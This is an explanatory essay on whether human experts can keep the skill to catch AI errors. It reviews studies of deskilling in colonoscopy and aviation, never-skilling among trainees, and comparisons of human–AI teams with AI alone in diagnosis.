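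A checker must know the tool well enough to decide which answers to doubt, and the field well enough to tell whether the doubt is justified. Pesapane lists nine skills for working with AI and says that none of them is about finding the cancer. But the first is to interpret the mammogram before opening the program's output, which is useful only to someone who can read mammograms.

Knowledge of a tool's usual faults goes out of date faster than knowledge of a subject such as anatomy, which lasts for a career. In August 2025, a single software release introduced a new fault in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. A checker who looked only where the old version had gone wrong would have missed it, so some checks should be random even when the tool's usual faults are well known.

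## Do experts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Doctors may get worse at spotting small growths on a screen if a program usually finds them first, even if they still remember their anatomy. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling, and it worried engineers and psychologists long before modern AI.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants where operators had begun to watch computers run processes that they used to control by hand. Her argument goes roughly like this:

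1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People are left to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.
2. Skills fade without use, and knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall.
3. A takeover usually happens when the process is behaving abnormally, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation.
4. The better the automation works, the less practice people get.
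5. Therefore, the most reliable automation leaves people least prepared for the moments when it needs them.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for years may also overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

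The second premise most needs testing. Bainbridge supported it by comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, which doesn't show how quickly an expert loses skill. The third premise fits an industrial plant or an aircraft better than a medical scan, because a program can miss a growth that a person would easily see.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly use such a system do worse without it.

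Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months or so after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

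| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its arrival | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its arrival | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its arrival | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

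The detection rate matters because patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues found, in more than 300,000 American colonoscopies, that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. If the same relationship held in Poland, a six-point fall would raise that risk by about 20%. But Corley's team compared different doctors, and a change in one doctor's rate may not have the same effect. The Polish study also found almost no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though there were too few to rule out a real difference.

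### What else could explain the fall?

The study had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same months, so the effects of any other change at the time could be mistaken for effects of AI. One such change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

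In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. But the figures for the rise in their workload leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so their total workload may have risen much less.

A change in the patients seems a more serious problem. The later group included more men, which should raise the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should lower it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they divided ages only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. The two centres with the highest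 initial rates also had the largest falls, which may be partly because their initial rates were unusually high by chance.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". This pattern makes it less likely that one bad centre caused the result. But the screening programme stopped nationwide, which could have affected all four centres at once.

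The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before doctors started using it, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, as would a decline in the doctors' own performance that AI only partly offset. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using AI.

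Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period, so the passage of time probably didn't cause the fall. That is reasonable, but it also makes it less likely that AI caused the doctors to lose skill.

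The doctors also kept practising without AI, in nearly half of the examinations in the later period, so Bainbridge's second premise, that unused skills fade, hardly applies to them. The researchers' explanation is that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes reduced effort better than lost skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the study, offers a more favourable explanation. Doctors may put less effort into spotting growths because they put more into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The study didn't measure those other parts, so it can't show whether patients gained anything in return. In a reply published with the letter, three of the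 study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

The best later evidence comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

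| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. But the uncertainty range for that group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the one in Poland remains possible. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little reason to come to depend on it.

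When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that the effect needs more research but that people who use AI should know they risk losing some of their skills.

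A Japanese study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half its rooms. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before AI kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

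In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are generally easier to see than tiny polyps, so it is also possible that more of the seriously ill patients were examined without AI, in which case the two groups weren't as similar as they seemed.

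### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

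Those results suggest that mental skills may fade sooner than physical ones. That would be a problem for people who check AI, because recognising a wrong answer is much like recognising a failed instrument. But the study was small, and Casner's team had no earlier tests of the same pilots for comparison.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found more of a problem with manual control. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. But long-haul pilots get less practice partly because they make fewer flights, so automation doesn't explain the whole difference.

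The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because a pilot can become less precise and still land safely on an ordinary day. Casner's pilots could still fly the aircraft, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely pilots flew it.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable. It had seen an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

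### Drivers, lawyers and accountants

There seems to be no good study of drivers' unaided skills before and after years of using driver assistance. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, ten people drove a Volvo with driver assistance for four weeks. By the end they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. This shows that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system, but not that they become worse at driving without it. Most people who use these systems still drive by hand some of the time, which probably protects their basic control of the car.

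There is even less evidence on whether lawyers lose skill. Nobody seems to have tested the same lawyers' unaided research before and after long use of AI. Fake citations in court filings don't show that lawyers have lost skill, because a lawyer who never looked up a case may still have known how to do it.

The closest example from office work may be a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Lenharo describes. The accountants had used an automated system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clear loss of skill, but in only one group doing one kind of work.

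### Lost skill or lost effort?

A person has lost a skill if they can no longer do the task well even when they try. If they could still do it well but don't look as hard, they are making less effort. A missed adenoma harms the patient equally in both cases, but the remedies differ. Practice can restore a skill, but it may do little for a doctor who can still recognize an adenoma and has stopped searching carefully.

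| | If skill is lost | If effort is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work without AI | Worse | Worse |
| An announced test without AI | Still worse | Close to normal |
| After AI is removed for good | Slow recovery, through practice | Probably quick recovery |

Habits complicate this distinction. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Someone used to waiting for a mark may need a while to start searching properly again, even if they are trying.

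To tell lost skill from reduced effort, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more. The Polish trial randomised examinations rather than doctors, so all its doctors were exposed to AI. The researchers would then measure both groups without AI, first in ordinary work and then in an announced test with a reward for finding every growth. If the AI group did worse only in ordinary work, the cause would probably be reduced effort. If it also did worse in the test, the cause would probably be lost skill. It would also help to record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which the Polish study had no data on.

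Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such trials need fewer doctors because each doctor is compared with themselves. But if a doctor used AI first and lost some skill, the loss could carry over into the period without AI and make the harm look smaller than it was.

If AI caused the fall in Poland at all, the doctors seem more likely to have been making less effort than to have lost skill, because the fall happened quickly and they were still practising. The pilots and accountants seem more likely to have lost skill, since they had gone for long periods with little practice. A doctor who used AI in every colonoscopy for ten years would be in a similar position to the accountants, but none of these colonoscopy studies tested anyone like that.

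## How will newcomers learn to catch errors if AI does the practice work?

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had decades of experience before AI arrived, so they already had skills to lose. People who start training now may use AI from the first day. Their ability to catch its errors will depend partly on whether they still get the practice that made earlier doctors and lawyers good at the work.

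People usually build this kind of skill by handling many cases, finding out whether they were right, and moving on to harder ones while someone more experienced watches. They need many cases partly because the important ones are rare. American rules require a doctor to interpret at least 240 mammograms under supervision before reading them alone. If 1% of those show cancer, the doctor will see only two or three cancers, so teaching hospitals also keep files of unusual cases. Supervision lets beginners attempt cases they might get wrong without their mistakes harming patients.

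| Trainee | Work that taught the skill | What AI can now do of it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology resident | Reading a scan and drafting the report before a senior doctor does | Mark suspicious areas and draft the report |
| Junior lawyer | Reading dozens of decisions to find the few that matter | Find the decisions, summarise them and draft the memo |
| Learner driver | Watching for hazards, choosing a speed, judging gaps | Keep the lane and the distance, or do all the driving |
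| Trainee remote assistant | Their own years of driving | The same driving |

Newcomers learn some of what they know from work that looks wasteful. A junior lawyer who reads 40 decisions to find three relevant ones also learns roughly what the other 37 say, and may later notice when a brief leaves one of them out. If AI provides only the three, the lawyer saves a day but learns much less about the field.

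In driving, this is still mostly a future problem, because nearly everyone learns by driving a car themselves. British learners take about 45 hours of lessons on average and practise privately for another 22. But the remote assistants who help driverless cars rely on what they learned from their own driving. The licence that Waymo requires shows only that an agent once passed a test, and someone who has travelled by driverless taxi ever since may rarely have driven near a school bus.

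### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Never-skilling, unlike deskilling, means that a person never becomes good at a task because a machine did the work through which people learn it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) add mis-skilling in *AI as Teammate*, which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning.

Suppose a program regularly misses a certain kind of faint wrist fracture. A radiologist who once could find these fractures but no longer can is deskilled. A resident who never learned to look for them is never-skilled. A resident who has seen the program label hundreds of these scans as normal, and now believes the faint line is normal, is mis-skilled. The mis-skilled resident is probably the worst checker, because they will confidently make the same mistake as the program.

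The evidence for mis-skilling is thin so far. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead a student about the current case. To show mis-skilling, researchers would also have to find students repeating the same mistake in later cases without the explanations.

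Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare against. A supervisor who sees only finished work may not notice it. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-written note was excellent but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Trainees may not notice either. In a 2019 study that the same paper describes, 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and at least 95% of them overestimated how well they had done. The study predates chatbots, so AI didn't cause the overconfidence, but a tool that makes trainees' work look better is unlikely to reduce it.

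Most training programmes are too small to learn much from comparing this year's trainees with earlier ones. Suppose a hospital tests five residents a year on 20 planted errors each. Last year's group found 80 of the 100, and this year's found 70. With so few errors, the true change could plausibly be anything from a 2-point improvement to a 22-point decline. Even a clear difference might have a cause other than AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practised differently from established users, in a way consistent with using AI help. Its tests ruled out two other explanations but could not show that AI was responsible.

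### What programmers learned with AI help

The clearest experiment comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, with instructions and web search available. Half also had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write a full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, working out what code did and understanding the concepts.

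The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. With a gap of that size, a random person who worked without AI would outscore a random person who worked with it about 70% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

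The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a checker needs most. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working and had to fix them, compared with one for a typical participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. They had not planned to compare question types, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

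They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
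| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average of the group that had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Because participants chose how to use the AI, those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers, or more curious, and might have scored well anyway. To test whether AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things, a trial would have to assign people at random to a way of using the assistant.

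This evidence comes from another field and covers about an hour. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio, whereas a medical resident trains for years and has to pass exams. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. But newer tools can complete a whole programming task with much less input, which would leave a beginner even less to practise. Anthropic, which sells such tools, employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship, so commercial interest is unlikely to have inflated the result.

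### AI as a tutor

An assistant that does a task and a tutor that teaches it can run on the same AI model. In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used neither. The tutor's students did about as well as that last group, despite their much higher practice scores.

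At McGill University in Montreal, 70 medical students practised removing a simulated brain tumour. Those who got feedback on their technique from an AI tutor performed better than those whom a human expert taught remotely. A later analysis found that the AI-taught students had also picked up slower, less efficient movements, which nobody had meant to teach. This mild case of mis-skilling came from a tutor that measured only some parts of good technique. In a 2025 trial by the same research group, students did better when a human teacher used the AI's measurements to tailor the lesson than when the AI taught alone.

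Most of the evidence on law students concerns the work they produce. In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave students six legal tasks, and AI tools generally made their work faster and better. But the trial measured what students produced with the tools, which doesn't show whether they could then write a good memo alone or find the mistake in somebody else's.

Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The benefit in the later review was clearest when students could also use calculators in the test, so it is weaker evidence about unaided skill. Students using a calculator also still have to decide what to calculate, whereas they can leave that decision to a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues consider this a plausible reason, though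 not yet an established one, that AI could affect skills differently.

### The surgeon who no longer needed help

Trainees can lose practice even when a machine doesn't do the task for them. In a 2019 study, researcher Matthew Beane observed surgery at five American hospitals over two years and interviewed people at 13 more. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee spends hours working inside the patient and takes on more as they improve. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments, so the trainee mostly watched.

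Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot. They specialised in it early, at the expense of their general training, and rehearsed on simulators and with recordings. They also found chances to operate with little supervision near the limit of their ability, when the rules called for the most supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning" because the approved way of learning no longer worked and hospitals discouraged the methods that did.

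His fieldwork explains how practice disappears but doesn't measure what happened to patients. Still, the explanation fits AI well. Senior lawyers used to give research to juniors because that was the cheapest way to get it done, and the juniors learned as a side effect. If a tool drafts the memo in five minutes, the firm has to choose to pay extra for a junior to do it.

### Are there fewer places to learn?

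Employers can also stop hiring juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the best American figures, drawn from payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

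Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge that comes from practice. If so, employers are keeping the people who have that knowledge and hiring fewer beginners who would acquire it. But the study doesn't show that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, and it shrinks after adjustment for education and is smaller in national surveys than in these payroll records.

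Evidence from other countries is mixed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a French study of more than 1,500 occupations, and reports that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. The study, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, also found that fewer contracts were ending, so employers may have had fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

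*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that, up to December 2025, employment in Canada generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. A newer government study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Yet the Bank of Canada found that it had become harder for unemployed people to get highly exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones.

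These averages are weak evidence about the professions that check AI in courts and hospitals. American law graduates of 2024 had a record employment rate of more than 93%, according to the National Association for Law Placement. But large firms choose many of their recruits about two years ahead, so that figure partly reflects decisions made before the current tools existed. In radiology, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions, 4% more than the year before.

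A training post doesn't guarantee practice. A resident in one of those 1,208 positions could spend four years looking at scans that a program has already marked, and the problem wouldn't appear in hiring figures.

### What could replace the lost practice?

Simulators have the longest record as a substitute for practice on the job. In a 2002 trial with 16 surgical residents, those trained in virtual reality made about a sixth as many errors as the others when operating on patients' gallbladders. Simulators can also teach people to notice danger. In a study of about 5,000 newly licensed Californian teenagers, some did a short computer exercise on spotting places where a hazard might be hidden, such as a crossing behind a parked lorry. Over the next year, the young men who did the exercise had about 24% fewer crashes than the young men who didn't. The young women showed no significant benefit,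 for reasons that are still unclear.

A simulator covers only the situations its designers thought to include. It can show a trainee remote assistant 50 school buses in an afternoon, in rain and at dusk, which would take years on the road. It can prepare trainees for a new fault in next month's software only by making them good at judging what is happening on the street.

A cheaper method is to have trainees attempt each case before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies comparing students who tried to solve problems before being taught how with students who were taught first. Those who tried first understood the ideas better by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but useful gain. The studies were about ordinary teaching, not AI. Trainees who attempt a case first may also still defer to the AI afterwards, as did the mammography readers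 who changed correct ratings to match the AI's wrong one.

Even so, only this method can give the hospital or law firm a continuous record of how well the trainee does unaided, provided the software saves each first attempt. Without that record, it lacks the evidence it needs to detect never-skilling. The trainee also needs to learn the true outcome, from a biopsy or a judge's ruling, because feedback from the AI alone would teach them to agree with it.

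Libraries of past errors help with a different shortage, the small number of errors that trainees see in ordinary work. A trainee who reviews 5,000 outputs from a machine with a 0.1% error rate will see about five errors and may not notice all of them. A library of 100 errors contains as many as 100,000 ordinary outputs would. Trainees need such a library more as the machine improves. A 2006 study of firefighters provides evidence that people learn from other people's mistakes. Those who studied stories of past incidents that included errors did better on new scenarios than those who studied versions in which everything went right.

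The library should also contain plenty of correct outputs, or trainees will learn to flag everything. A good score may overstate their skill, because errors are rarer in ordinary work, and rare errors are harder to spot. Someone also has to keep adding new errors, because AI tools change quickly.

Trainees and their supervisors still have to decide when AI may help. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks one at a time, according to what each learner already knows. Some tasks would go to the AI, learners would do some with its support, and some would stay with a human teacher. This is more sensible than one rule for a whole year group, but the framework is untested. It also relies on learners to judge their own knowledge, which the 157 medical students did badly. A supervisor with a record of the learner's unaided attempts could judge it better.

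Telling learners not to use AI may not stop them. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Participants complied only after the researchers switched recruitment platforms and recorded their screens. Many medical trainees have even less guidance. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI.

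## When is a machine the better checker?

Training people to catch a machine's errors is useful only if they remove more errors than they add. When the machine is more accurate than the person checking it, the person may add at least as many errors as they remove. This is the strongest argument against relying on experts as checkers.

Overriding a machine increases the number of right answers only if the checker is more accurate than the machine in the cases overridden. A doctor who is less accurate than a program overall can still improve on its results by overriding it only in the kinds of cases where the doctor is more accurate.

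Experts often can't tell when to overrule a machine. About 90% of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm they could override. In Austin, a Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo has a far better injury record than human drivers, which suggests that a machine can sometimes do most of the work without anyone able to overrule it.

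### How far ahead can a machine be?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

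Most medical AI gets all of a patient's information at once, but MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation used to test the system. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system or the physician can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing only what a doctor would learn from that question or test. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would suggest that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis, which counts as right if it would lead to much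 the same treatment as the published one.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays the roles of five doctors. The first keeps a list of likely diseases, the second picks tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading theory, the fourth watches costs and the fifth checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, the same model treated an antibiotic as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. With the roles, its questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and it got the diagnosis right at less than a quarter of the cost.

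The simulation was harder than real practice in one respect, because the physicians were generalists working alone who would probably refer such patients to specialists. It was easier in another, because nobody had to examine a patient or get a clear account from someone in pain. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so the results can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The study also didn't measure whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

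The setting probably doesn't explain all of a lead this large, and there is some evidence from real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of patients Beth Israel's emergency department had already treated. With the information available at triage, the model found the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model had only the written record, and no patient's care depended on its answer.

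### Do people improve on a better machine?

Neither result shows what would happen if a physician reviewed the machine's answers. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was wrong 17 times in 100. If its errors were independent of the physicians' errors, a physician with reference books would be right in about six of those 17 cases and wrong in about 53 of the 83 that the system got right. To improve on the system, the physician would have to recognise those six among at least 59 disagreements. The real number is probably below six, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too.

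*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that puts results from different tasks on the same scale. But the combination usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
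|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they added four more errors to the AI's answers than they fixed. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it.

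Diagnosis and bail decisions are choices between options, the kind of task on which the combination did worst. Checking a legal brief is also mostly a series of yes-or-no decisions, so the better result for creative work is relevant to drafting a brief but much less to reviewing one.

The comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and picking the winner after the experiment gives that side the benefit of any luck. Many participants were also students or online workers, who lack the expertise of a senior radiologist. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, so a person who adds four small errors but prevents one death would count as a failure.

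A newer study, limited to generative AI, found the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

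People may also do better if they can learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers from the 2024 review and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better in experiments that told participants whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need clear feedback to develop sound intuition, but the researchers call the finding tentative.

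In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and listed where they disagreed. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, but its lead over the two groups that used it could be due to chance. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's view improved the diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. A hospital that will employ doctors anyway would therefore benefit from giving them the AI, but there is no sign in these results that the doctors made the AI more accurate.

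### How machines check

An automated checker works best when it can compare an answer with a record. A citation checker finds each citation in a brief, looks up the volume and page in a database of decisions, and compares the case name there with the one in the brief. It would have flagged the Tennessee lawyers' "Jones v. Hamilton County" by its page number. Software can also compare quotations word for word with the decisions they come from. But a citation checker will raise a false alarm when a real decision is missing from the database, and it will pass a real case that has nothing to do with the argument.

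Medical images have no such record, so the machine has to act as a second reader. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, one radiologist and a program together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. On that evidence, a program can replace one of the two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found.

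Machines can also check people's work. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool that clinics in Nairobi have tried, which reviews clinicians' notes. Where the work is open-ended, an organisation can ask several language models the same question, or have them rate one model's answer, and send the disagreements to a person. This is cheap, but its value depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

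### When do two checkers catch more than one?

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. The share that both miss is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If there are 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. The second misses 10 of those 100, for a combined miss rate of 1%, only if its misses are independent of the first one's.

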